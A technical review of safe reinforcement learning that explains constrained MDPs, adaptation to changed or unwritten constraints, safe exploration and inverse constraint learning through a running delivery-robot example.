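The guarantee is hard and applies throughout retraining, but it covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall through the new holes while it learns where they are. The guarantee requires finitely many states, a safe starting policy and an agent that never randomises, which rules out the delivery robot's coin toss. The computed bounds become looser for larger networks, so the permitted ranges may be too narrow for the agent to learn much. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can also keep a retrained agent safe, but object that it may hide the forgetting instead of preventing it.

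### When the constraint itself keeps changing

Theorists study whether an agent can keep up with a changing constraint by measuring two totals over $T$ episodes. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints, and violation is the amount by which the agent's costs exceed the limit. An algorithm succeeds if both totals grow more slowly than $T$, because the averages per episode then shrink toward zero.

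Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, prove that when costs vary at random around fixed averages, an agent can keep both regret and total violation to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, even if the rewards change arbitrarily. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average violation falls to about a tenth. The violation bound also holds if only episodes above the limit count, so the agent can't make up for early violations by being extra careful later.

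Safety guarantees are stronger when the agent knows a safe policy in advance. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent that starts with a policy strictly within the limits can satisfy them in every episode with high probability. If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the total violation can stay below a constant, however long training lasts.

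All of these results assume that the constraint is noisy but otherwise fixed. If it can change arbitrarily between episodes, a 2009 theorem by Mannor and colleagues rules out achieving both low regret and low violation. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) specifies that the theorem applies when regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight that satisfies the constraints *on average*.

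The delivery robot shows why. Suppose it makes 200 trips and may slip 20 times in total. For the first 100 trips, the short route has its usual slip probability of 0.2. The robot doesn't know which of two things will happen next:

- **The patch dries completely.** Always taking the short route then averages exactly 20 slips, so this policy is feasible in hindsight. To have low regret, the robot must have taken the short route on nearly all of the first 100 trips.
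- **The patch dries partly, and the slip probability falls to 0.1.** The best feasible policy takes the short route on two-thirds of all trips, or about 133. A robot that took it on the first 100 has already used up its 20 slips. It can take the short route 33 more times and exceed the limit by about 3 slips, or it can stay on the dry route and give up about 133 units of reward.

With ten times as many trips, both losses are ten times as large, so their averages per trip don't shrink. The robot also can't hedge, because the first 100 trips look the same in both cases. The difficulty disappears if the comparison policy must respect the limit at every stage, since it could then take the short route on only half the trips.

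Researchers usually respond to the theorem by lowering the target for reward. When conditions change arbitrarily, the algorithm of Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues keeps violation low and guarantees a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some policy always satisfies the constraints. If each robot trip counts as a single decision, the dry route has a margin of 0.1, so the guaranteed fraction is about 9 percent, while always taking the dry route would earn a third of the unconstrained return. The algorithm may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the guarantee itself would be of little use to the delivery company.

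The same algorithm handles both cases by adjusting how much weight it gives recent observations. While its total violation is small enough to be due to chance, it estimates each cost by an ordinary average, so after 100 observations the newest counts for 1 percent of the estimate. If the violation grows beyond that level, recent observations count for more.

### Hazards that nobody listed

None of these experiments introduces a kind of hazard that was missing from both the training and the specification. The hazards are speeding, tipped mugs, high or low glucose, collisions and holes in the ice, and the designer had already written each one into a cost function or safety rule.

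The theory of changing constraints comes closer because it lets the cost function change completely between episodes. But the agent observes the new costs of the actions it takes, so something must already be measuring the new harm. Similarly, Coursey and colleagues' formal definition of safe continual learning lets each task have its own cost functions and limits, though their benchmarks keep these the same across tasks.

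Some researchers name events that could make their methods fail. Kwon, Lamp and Feng mention unannounced meals and acute stress, which could each invalidate the glucose forecasts, and Tomashevskiy mentions abrupt changes outside the data the predictor learned from. Even these events are new causes of harms that the agent's constraints already cover.

A direct test would need a second cost function that evaluators record but the agent never receives. For example, in Safety Gym's easier goal tasks, where hitting the vase doesn't count as a cost, evaluators could train agents with different limits on entering danger zones and check whether a stricter limit makes the robot hit the vase more or less often.

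## Can a trained agent obey a new constraint without retraining?

Suppose evaluators find that a robot keeps hitting a vase that its cost function ignores. They could add the vase to the cost function and retrain, but this takes time and new trials, and the robot may forget other safe behaviour. Several methods let a trained agent respond to a changed constraint with little or no further training. Each needs preparation beforehand, and that preparation determines which changes the agent can handle.

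### The cost limit as an input

The simplest change is a new cost limit. For limits up to 0.2, the delivery robot's best probability of taking the short route is five times the limit, so it is 0.5 at a limit of 0.1 and 0.25 at a limit of 0.05. A policy that takes the limit as an input could learn this pattern and apply it to a limit that wasn't used in training, such as 0.07. The pattern ends above 0.2, because a probability can't exceed 1. A policy trained only on limits up to 0.1 would have no data showing this.

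Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO), the method of Yao and colleagues, learns such a policy in two stages. Several agents first collect data, each under its own limit. From these data, CCPO learns critics in which the limit $d$ appears separately from the state and action:

$$Q_c(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)\cdot z(d)$$

Here $\psi$ and $z$ are lists of numbers that neural networks produce. If $z$ changes smoothly with the limit, training on a few limits is enough to estimate costs at the limits between them. In the second stage, CCPO calculates the best action probabilities for many limits and trains one network to reproduce them, without needing an agent to collect data under the intermediate limits.

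The researchers trained agents at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at 13 limits from 10 to 70. In the "circle" tasks, simulated robots earn reward for running in a circle that is wider than the safe region. In the "run" tasks, they must go fast without crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. The table gives the average cost above the limit, with rewards in brackets.

| Task | CCPO | Lagrangian method with the limit added to the state | Weighted combination of two Lagrangian policies |
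|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 (711) | 5.3 (774) | 4.5 (699) |
| Car, circle | 1.6 (406) | 12.2 (332) | 7.8 (461) |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 (631) | 13.2 (694) | 6.6 (381) |
| Drone, run | 0.2 (459) | 8.7 (356) | 48.0 (462) |
| Ant, run | 3.1 (661) | 8.5 (616) | 0.2 (630) |

CCPO had the smallest excess of the three methods on every task except the ant's. When its critics did not treat the limit separately, its excess on the drone's circle task rose from 0.3 to 8.7.

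In theory, it is easy to meet a limit between two others. An agent can toss a coin before each episode to choose between a policy with an average cost of 20 and one with an average cost of 40. Its average cost is then exactly 30, however complicated its body is. The baseline instead combines the two policies at every step, which can produce movements that neither policy would make. This may explain the poor results in the last column. With the coin toss, however, half of the episodes still come from the policy that averages 40, and no mixture of the two can meet a limit of 10.

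*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent entirely on recorded episodes. The agent is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It takes as input the latest states and actions, along with two targets, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. During training, the targets are the reward and cost that followed in each recording, so the network learns which actions lead to which totals. In use, an operator enters the starting targets, and a program subtracts each reward and cost as it arrives. The cost target therefore works like the remaining budget in Sauté RL.

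The operator's two targets can conflict. If the operator asks for a reward of 80 at a cost of at most 10, and no recorded episode achieved both, the network might pursue the reward and exceed the cost limit. The researchers therefore copy the best recorded episodes that stay within a given cost, label the copies with rewards too high to achieve at that cost, and add them to the data. The copies train the network to stay within the cost limit and fall short on reward when it can't meet both targets.

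The next table shows averages over five tasks at a cost limit of 10. Cost is expressed as a multiple of that limit, and a reward of 100 equals that of the best recorded episode.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83 | 0.72 |
| The same without the relabelled copies | 85 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary transformer with a cost target | 86 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71 | 0.39 |

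When Liu and colleagues changed the cost target after training, the agent's actual cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. Once the target exceeded the highest cost in the training recordings, the actual cost levelled off, so the agent stopped following the target but stayed safely below it. The network caused no harm while it trained on these recordings, but they came from a PID Lagrangian agent whose limit the researchers had gradually raised to obtain a wide range of costs. On a real robot, that earlier agent would have caused harm while the recordings were being made.

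In both methods the operator can change the number $d$ but not the cost function $c$. If the delivery robot's input is a limit on slips, no setting of that limit forbids collisions. An operator who heard about accidents in the warehouse might lower the limit to zero. The robot would then always take the dry route past the forklifts and collide on 30 percent of trips.

### Separating costs from dynamics

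A cost critic has to learn where the agent will go and how costly it is to be there. When the cost function changes, only the second part is out of date, but an ordinary critic mixes the two. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, keep them apart. Their method, the Safe Deep Successor Representation (SafeDSR), describes each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and treats the cost as a weighted sum of them:

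$$c(s,a) \approx w_c\cdot\phi(s,a)$$

The expected future cost is then a weighted sum with the same weights:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) \approx w_c\cdot M^\pi(s,a), \qquad M^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The successor features $M^\pi$ give the discounted amount of each feature that the agent will encounter. Learning them takes many trials because they depend on the dynamics. Fitting new weights $w_c$ is much easier because it only requires examples of states and actions with their new costs.

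Suppose the delivery robot has two features, "crosses the wet patch" and "crosses the forklift lane". Without discounting, $M$ is $(1, 0)$ for the short route and $(0, 1)$ for the dry route. If only slips count, the weights are $(0.2, 0)$, so the predicted cost is 0.2 for the short route and 0 for the dry route. If the company also starts counting collisions, the second weight becomes 0.3, and so does the predicted cost of the dry route. The robot doesn't have to relearn where its routes lead, but somebody has to supply the new weight or let the robot measure it.

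If the wet patch were the only feature, the dry route would have $M = 0$, so its predicted cost would be 0 for every weight. The features must therefore already distinguish the new hazard from harmless situations, and a network that learns features only from the old rewards and costs gets little training signal to do so. SafeDSR partly addresses this by also training the features to reconstruct the full state and action, which preserves information that does not yet affect cost.

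$M^\pi$ also depends on the current policy. If the new costs make the agent take very different paths, the old successor features become inaccurate and the agent has to relearn them. SafeDSR therefore reduces retraining but doesn't always avoid it.

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in a simulated maze. The agent had to reach a goal, and each step in a marked area added 1 to a cost that was limited to 5 per episode. They counted how often each method reached the goal within the limit over 500,000 training steps. With one room, SafeDSR succeeded about 3,800 times, while a PID Lagrangian method succeeded 6,900 times. With two rooms, SafeDSR succeeded about 2,100 times and the next-best method about 100 times. With three rooms, SafeDSR was the only method that regularly succeeded, although its typical cost at the end of training was 5.8, slightly over the limit. The researchers had tuned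 SafeDSR for these mazes but used default settings for most of the other methods.

They then changed the marked area, which had been a diamond. In one test, it became a large square that left much less safe space. In the other, they swapped the safe and forbidden areas, except for small connections to the start and the goal. They adapted the agent in stages, first adjusting the reward and cost weights, then the penalty weight, and finally training the whole model for another 100,000 updates. With the square, the first stage alone moved the agent's paths toward the new safe region. The agent also found a way through the swapped map, where it had to cross the areas it had learned to avoid.

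Retraining the whole model sometimes made these paths worse. Girstl and colleagues suspect that the agent lacked good features for areas it had rarely entered. If so, obeying the first constraint makes a later one harder to learn, because the better an agent obeys, the less data it has about the places it avoids. Training the features beforehand on random observations from the entire map helped. For a warehouse robot, the researchers suggest adding pictures of the empty building. Their evidence for adaptation is mainly drawings of the agent's paths, because success rates on different maps aren't comparable.

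### Choosing from a library of policies

Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, in *TRAM*, leave all of the agent's parameters unchanged. TRAM, short for "Test-Time Risk Adaptation with Mixture of Agents", starts from a library of policies that trained on related tasks without any safety constraint. When an operator specifies a new hazard, the method calculates a risk score $F$ for each policy $\pi_j$ from $\rho^{\pi_j}$, the shares of discounted time that the policy spends in each state and action. For a forbidden region, the score rises steeply as the time spent there approaches a tolerance. At every step, the agent then considers each policy $j$ and action $a$ and takes the action with the highest value of

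$$S_j(s,a) = Q_j(s,a) - w\,F(\rho^{\pi_j})$$

where $Q_j$ is the reward that policy $j$ would earn on the new task after action $a$. This amounts to a fixed penalty that the operator applies after training, and it has a familiar weakness: the operator has to guess the weight $w$. Optionally, the method can exclude every policy whose risk score is above a threshold.

If the delivery robot's library contains one policy for each route, a new penalty on collisions can switch the robot from the dry route to the short one. If slips and collisions both matter, neither policy is acceptable, and TRAM can keep the robot at its base only if the library includes a policy that does so. Chehade and colleagues therefore advise against training the library cautiously, because cautious policies tend to resemble one another, and a behaviour that looks risky under the current constraint may be the safest one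 when the constraint changes.

The risk scores can also be misleading because each one describes a policy that the agent follows from start to finish, while TRAM can switch policies at any step. Suppose one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right. Both have a risk of zero, but an agent that starts on the left and switches halfway could hit the obstacle. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge this and present their method as an approximation.

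In one test of TRAM, a simulated two-jointed arm had a new target and a barrier that no policy in its library had trained with. The arm failed in 85 percent of attempts when it chose actions by reward alone and in 26 percent with TRAM, though it ended slightly farther from its target with TRAM. In a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, TRAM reduced the probability of hitting a new circular barrier from 50 to 21 percent, measured over 1,000 episodes. These are large improvements without retraining, but an arm that fails in a quarter of its attempts still needs a safety filter. The operator also had to know the hazard's location and size.

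### Rules in plain language

People usually state new rules in words. Yang, Hu and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built a benchmark called HazardWorld, in which an agent collects objects while obeying a written constraint. Crowd workers wrote 984 constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot, of three kinds:

- **Budgetary** constraints limit how often the agent may enter an unsafe area, such as five steps on lava.
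- **Relational** constraints set a minimum distance from something.
- **Sequential** constraints depend on earlier events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

In the grid world, a network called the constraint interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's surroundings as input and produces a map of the forbidden cells and an estimate of how many violations the sentence allows. A second network chooses actions based on the surroundings, this map and the violations so far. The interpreter trains first, on episodes of random movement where the simulator provides the correct map. The action network then trains with projection-based CPO, using costs from the interpreter.

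The tests used new sentences and new rewards. A key worth 3 points in training, for example, was now worth −3. The agent trained further on the new rewards but received no signal when it violated a constraint, so it could avoid violations only by understanding the sentence. It generally earned more reward with fewer violations than an agent that processed text and observations in a single network. In a separate test without further training, Yang and colleagues imposed several constraints at once by adding the constraints' maps together, although the agent had trained with only one at a time. The method again did better than the alternatives, but the researchers consider its absolute scores far from satisfactory.

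The sentences were new, but the constraints they expressed came from the same set as in training. In the grid world, the dangerous things were always lava, water and grass. For the robot, the interpreter picks one of five known kinds of object. If a person typed "keep away from the broken glass", the interpreter could only pick one of those five, because it has no output for glass. A misread sentence is also hard to notice, because the agent still follows the wrong rule competently.

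### Editing an enforced specification

Khandelwal and colleagues object that a policy given a rule as input may still break it. Training makes obedience likely, but no component checks each action before the agent takes it. They propose keeping the rules outside the policy, in a specification that people can read and edit, and using a shield to enforce them.

The specification is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, with three parts. Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, such as placing only dishwasher-safe items in a dishwasher. Hard constraints forbid actions. Soft preferences express trade-offs, such as avoiding noise at night. The shield enforces only the hard constraints, so if an applicability rule must hold without exception, the designer has to turn it into a hard constraint. In one example, a tool suddenly requires a supervisor's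 approval. After an engineer adds this condition to the graph, the shield blocks the tool from the next step until the supervisor approves.

Khandelwal and colleagues prefer a graph to plain text because text is ambiguous and a shield needs conditions that a program can check. A language system could still translate a person's sentence into a proposed edit to the graph. The graph also records each change, so an engineer can trace a difference in behaviour to a specific edit. After ordinary retraining, the same difference might come from an accidental pattern in the new data.

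The proposal is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show how well a policy performs after its rules change. The researchers suggest measuring three things after each change: whether the agent still completes its task without further training, whether it breaks any constraint, and how quickly a little further training restores its performance.

Khandelwal and colleagues' guarantee requires a reliable link between the symbols in the graph and the agent's observations. Suppose a new rule forbids gripping fragile items with more than a certain force. If the robot's vision system classifies a wine glass as metal, the shield lets the robot crush it, even though the rule is correct and the shield works as designed. This requirement is demanding because an engineer has to ensure a reliable link for every symbol that a future rule might use. As with any shield, a rule about later consequences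 also needs a new invariant safe set.

### Learning the new task from experience

The methods so far need someone to describe the change, or at least enter a new number. Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a little experience. The agent then learns the details of the constraint on its own, as long as it receives a cost signal.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, assume that training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. The tasks can differ in their dynamics, rewards and cost functions. Training has three parts:

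1. Draw many tasks and keep a smaller set of clearly different ones, large enough that a new task will very probably be close to one of them.
2. Learn a nearly optimal policy for each task in the set.
3. Learn one additional policy that satisfies the constraints of every task in the set with some margin.

In the real world, the agent doesn't know which task it faces. It can't simply try the policies from the second step, because a policy that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. It therefore mixes them with the policy that is safe everywhere and adjusts the mixture as it learns.

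Suppose the training tasks for the delivery robot have slip probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4. The dry route is safe in all of them. The robot can also take the short route on a quarter of its trips from the beginning, because even at a slip probability of 0.4 this causes an average of only 0.1 slips per trip. If it learns from experience that the true probability is 0.1, it can gradually increase its use of the short route to every trip.

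Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries in the real world keeps its expected cost within the limit. The number of trials needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$ measures how varied the family of tasks is. Without the training phase, the number of states and actions takes the place of $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$, and it can be much larger. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest cases. In a grid world with unknown test tasks, their method learned faster than the alternatives and explored safely.

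The proof requires a single policy that is safe for every task in the family, so a wider family requires a more cautious policy. If slip probabilities could reach 0.8, the robot could take the short route on only an eighth of its trips at first. The guarantee does not hold for tasks outside the family. On ice with a slip probability of 0.6, the robot's original starting mixture would average 0.15 slips per trip. Even the dry route would be unsafe if forklifts crossed it and no training task had included them.

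In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) train an agent that adapts without changing its parameters. Their method, SCARED, takes the policy's entire history on the new task as input, including the rewards and costs of earlier episodes, and the budget for the current episode. The network learns to use such histories by training on many tasks, so it can respond to an obstacle it hit two episodes ago just as it responds to its current position.

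The training objective requires the expected cost of every episode to stay within the limit, so that the agent can't treat its first attempts as free practice. SCARED uses an exact penalty summed over the $K$ episodes on a task:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_R^{(k)} \;-\; \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;J_C^{(k)} - d\big\}$$

$J_R^{(k)}$ and $J_C^{(k)}$ are the average return and cost of episode $k$. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and three successive episodes have average costs of 0.3, 0.12 and 0.05. The first two contribute excesses of 0.2 and 0.02, and the third contributes nothing, so the penalty doesn't push its cost lower. The weight $\lambda$ then rises in proportion to the largest excess, 0.2. A separate weight for each episode would make training less stable, because the weights for later episodes would get fewer updates whenever a training run ended early.

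Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED on navigation tasks with goals and obstacles arranged outside the training range, and on unseen running tasks within the training range. As the agent's history grew, it earned more reward at a lower constraint cost, and it acted more boldly when its cost budget was larger. It outperformed agents that imitated recorded learning histories and agents that updated their parameters on each new task.

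These tests go somewhat beyond the training tasks, but the agent still faces familiar kinds of hazard and receives a cost signal after each action. It may also have to hit an obstacle to detect it. That may be acceptable when the robot only bumps into a box, but a fall down a stairwell would leave it unable to use what it learned.

### Which methods keep a guarantee?

| Method | What can change | What must exist beforehand | Guarantee after the change |
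|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | Cost limit | Data collected at several limits | Bound on excess average cost, with unknown constants |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | Cost limit | Recordings with a range of costs | None |
| SafeDSR | Cost function | Features that can represent the new hazard | None |
| TRAM | Measure of risk | A policy in the library that avoids the hazard | Bound on risk that requires measuring the agent's actual behaviour |
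| HazardWorld agent | Wording and combination of rules | An interpreter that has trained on the same kinds of rule | None |
| Editable specification | Any rule in the existing vocabulary | Correct links between symbols and observations | No forbidden action at any step |
| Ni and Kamgarpour's method | Task within a known family | One policy that is safe for the whole family | High probability that every policy tried has an average cost within the limit |
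| SCARED | Task, cost budget | Training on similar tasks | None for a particular new task |

The bound for CCPO shrinks as the number of trained limits grows, if they are evenly spaced. Yao and colleagues derive it by assuming that the critics have exactly the form $\psi(s,a)\cdot z(d)$ and that $z$ is a polynomial in the limit plus random error. The bound is proportional to the size of this error, which nobody knows for a trained neural network. The theorem therefore gives a reason why more trained limits should help, but an operator can't use it to calculate how far the cost might exceed a limit of 30.

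Chehade and colleagues bound the true risk of a TRAM agent by a weighted average of the library's risk scores plus a term for the effects of switching. This term depends on how far the agent's behaviour departs from a mixture of the policies in the library. An operator can estimate it only by running the agent, preferably in a simulator that includes the new hazard.

SCARED also proves that its penalty has the same solutions as the constrained training problem. The proof assumes a zero duality gap and an optimal policy, so it justifies the choice of penalty but doesn't bound the cost of a trained network on an unfamiliar task.

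The editable specification and Ni and Kamgarpour's method have the most useful guarantees, but they handle different kinds of change. Editing the specification can forbid an action that was always allowed before, and the shield enforces the edit immediately, but a person has to know about the hazard and have a symbol for it. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent can identify an unfamiliar task without a description, but only within a family of tasks that someone chose before training, and its guarantee applies to average cost. Both also need correct signals during operation, the specification from the sensors behind its symbols and Ni and Kamgarpour's agent from whatever measures the cost.

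## Can an agent learn a constraint that nobody has written down?

A trained agent can adapt to a new rule if somebody describes the rule or provides a cost signal that reveals it. Some researchers want the agent to work out part of the constraint itself, by taking careful measurements, watching people who already obey the constraint, or having people judge what it did. The designer then doesn't have to write that part, but has to supply something else instead, such as demonstrations or judgments.

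### Exploring outward from a safe start

A Mars rover launches without detailed images of the ground it will drive on, so its operators judge which places are safe after it lands. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) aim to have the rover make these judgments itself without ever entering a dangerous place. Each state $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, which must be at least $h$ at every step. The agent is given $h$ but must learn $g$ from noisy measurements as it moves.

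To judge places it hasn't visited, the agent assumes that nearby places are similar. A Gaussian process turns this assumption into numbers. From a few measurements $\mathbf{y}$, it gives every state an estimate and a variance:

$$\mu(s) = \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

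The kernel $k(s,s')$ represents how strongly the designer expects the values at $s$ and $s'$ to be related. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel between $s$ and each measured place, the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel between every pair of measured places, and $\sigma_n$ is the typical measurement error.

Suppose the delivery robot can measure the grip of the floor and slips where grip is below 0.3. The designer expects grip to average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and to vary smoothly over distances of about 2 m. This gives the kernel $0.15^2 e^{-d^2/8}$ for two places $d$ metres apart, and the formulas apply to differences from 0.5. The sensor's typical error is 0.03. The robot measures a grip of 0.60 at its base, drives 2 m down the corridor and measures 0.50. The table shows the estimates, with lower bounds two standard deviations below them.

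| Distance from base | Estimate after first measurement | Lower bound | Estimate after second measurement | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 2 m | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 m | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 4 m | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

After the first measurement, the estimate is above 0.5 at every distance, but the robot may go only a little over 2 m because the lower bound falls below 0.3 beyond that. The second reading is lower than the first, but it reduces the uncertainty enough that the robot may go as far as 3 m. The robot needs another measurement before it may go to 4 m.

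Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, adds some safeguards to this idea:

1. It certifies a new state $s$ only if a state $s'$ in the current safe region satisfies $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$, where $l$ is the lower bound and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. If grip can change by at most 0.1 per metre, the lower bound of 0.54 at the robot's base certifies the first 2.4 m.
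2. It keeps only those states that the agent can reach safely and from which it can get back to the earlier safe region.
3. Among the safe states that might help enlarge the region, it sends the agent to the one with the widest confidence interval.
4. Once the region is large enough, the agent stops testing for safety and maximises reward inside it.

To decide when the certified region is large enough, the agent plans as if every uncertified state that might be safe were safe and gave the highest plausible reward, while the certified states gave the lowest. If the best plan still stays inside the certified region, further exploration isn't worthwhile.

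Wachi and Sui prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every state the agent visits is safe, from the first step of exploration onward. Few of the methods for expected cost can offer this. However, Wachi and Sui compare the agent only with what it could have reached safely, and a robot that can't safely cross a slippery strip will never discover a good corridor behind it.

The researchers tested SNO-MDP on a 40-by-30 grid of real Mars terrain, with a simulated rover and an invented reward. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe. The rover took no unsafe actions. The best version earned 81 percent of the reward of a rover that knew all the slopes and rewards beforehand, compared with 49 percent without early stopping. Two older methods also took no unsafe actions and earned 34 and 59 percent, so the best version improved on them in reward, not safety. The rover always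 moved exactly as commanded, and the researchers set the width of the confidence intervals by hand instead of calculating it from the theorem. The lack of unsafe actions therefore suggests that the method is safe on this terrain, but it is a weak test of the theorem.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows actions with uncertain outcomes. The agent must keep a safety value within a limit at every step while it learns the safety values and transition probabilities. It works backward from the end of the episode, as in computing a shield, and allows an action only if it estimates that every possible next state is safe. The total reward it gives up grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

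This agent starts with a lot of information. It knows the limit, the reward function and a list of features that determine the safety values and probabilities through a linear formula. It also knows one complete safe way to behave, which it needs for protection in the first episode, and which states could follow each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that it needs this last piece of information because an agent that wrongly believes an action could lead to danger will never try it, even if it is the best action available, and an agent that overlooks a real danger will eventually run into it.

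In the corridor example, the robot learns where the floor is slippery, but the designer had to decide that grip matters, install a sensor for it, choose 0.3 as the threshold, judge how smoothly grip varies and declare the floor at the base safe. SNO-MDP also requires advance knowledge of where each action leads, just as safety filters require a model of the dynamics.

### Watching what skilled people avoid

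People often obey rules they have never written down. A courier who has worked in the warehouse for years may avoid the wet corridor without ever mentioning it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to recover such rules from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a loop. The agent finds the best policy under the constraints it has inferred so far and compares it with the demonstrations. If its path goes somewhere the demonstrators never went, it adds a constraint there and tries again, until its behaviour matches theirs.

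Much of this work builds on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose paths with high returns. Under a set of constraints $C$, a permitted path $\xi$ with return $R(\xi)$ has the probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted paths. Forbidding a profitable path makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the remaining paths more probable. The method therefore looks for the constraint that removes as much probability as possible without removing any path that a demonstrator took.

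Suppose the warehouse also has a 12-step detour past an open stairwell, with a return of −2, and the courier always takes the dry route.

| Route | Return | Probability without constraints | Probability if the short route is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 98.2% | 0% |
| Dry | 2 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Detour past the stairwell | −2 | 0.03% | 1.8% |

Without constraints, the courier's choice would be very surprising, so the robot concludes that something on the short route is forbidden. Forbidding the detour as well would hardly improve the explanation, since the courier had no reason to go that way. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when the improvement in fit, measured by KL divergence, falls below a threshold, and they recommend 0.1. Here the first constraint improves the fit by 4.0 and the second by only 0.02, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid the stairwell and will take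 the detour if the other two routes close.

In the grid-world test, the algorithm also missed a forbidden diagonal move, because agents were very unlikely to make that move even if it were allowed. In a test with people, the researchers first learned a reward function from walks without an obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as blocked.

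### Several rules for the same behaviour

The robot can infer from the courier's behaviour that something is wrong with the short route, but not what it is. The rule might forbid the wet patch, the door before it or the whole corridor. All three rules exclude the same path, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. The difference matters once the patch dries or a new route goes through the same door.

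A rule that forbids everything the courier never did fits the data best. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always ends with this rule, which would leave the robot able only to copy the courier. They avoid it by adding one small constraint at a time. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual goal as the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. This is a reasonable way to avoid inventing rules, but it is dangerous because the smallest set omits every hazard that the data don't reveal.

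The courier might simply dislike the short corridor because it is dark. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so ICRL methods usually assume that the reward is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the opposite problem and proves that demonstrations provide less information about the reward when safety constraints restrict the demonstrator.

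Scobee and Sastry's method is also sensitive to mistakes, because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If the courier hurries through the wet corridor once, the robot can no longer infer a rule against doing so.

Some ICRL methods let the agent explore while it infers the constraint, which it may violate along the way. Others need recordings of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. Their method learns a model of the dynamics, makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and predicts the result. They prove that if the changed actions would bring a higher total reward, at least one of them must break the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen them. The proof assumes perfect predictions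 and a demonstrator who always finds the best permitted path. If a courier never noticed a permitted shortcut, for example, the method would wrongly infer that a constraint ruled it out.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the unsafe region their method learned with the true one. Their score was the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.71. The main earlier method for recorded data averaged 0.43, even though the earlier method also had recordings that could contain violations. On a task with a simulated ant, policies trained with the learned constraint broke the true one in about 15 of 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for the earlier method.

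Knowing the form of the constraint helps a lot. When the researchers specified that it was a boundary at an unknown position, a single demonstration from a simulated cheetah was enough to estimate that position as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. The estimate for the ant was −2.05, which erred on the side of caution.

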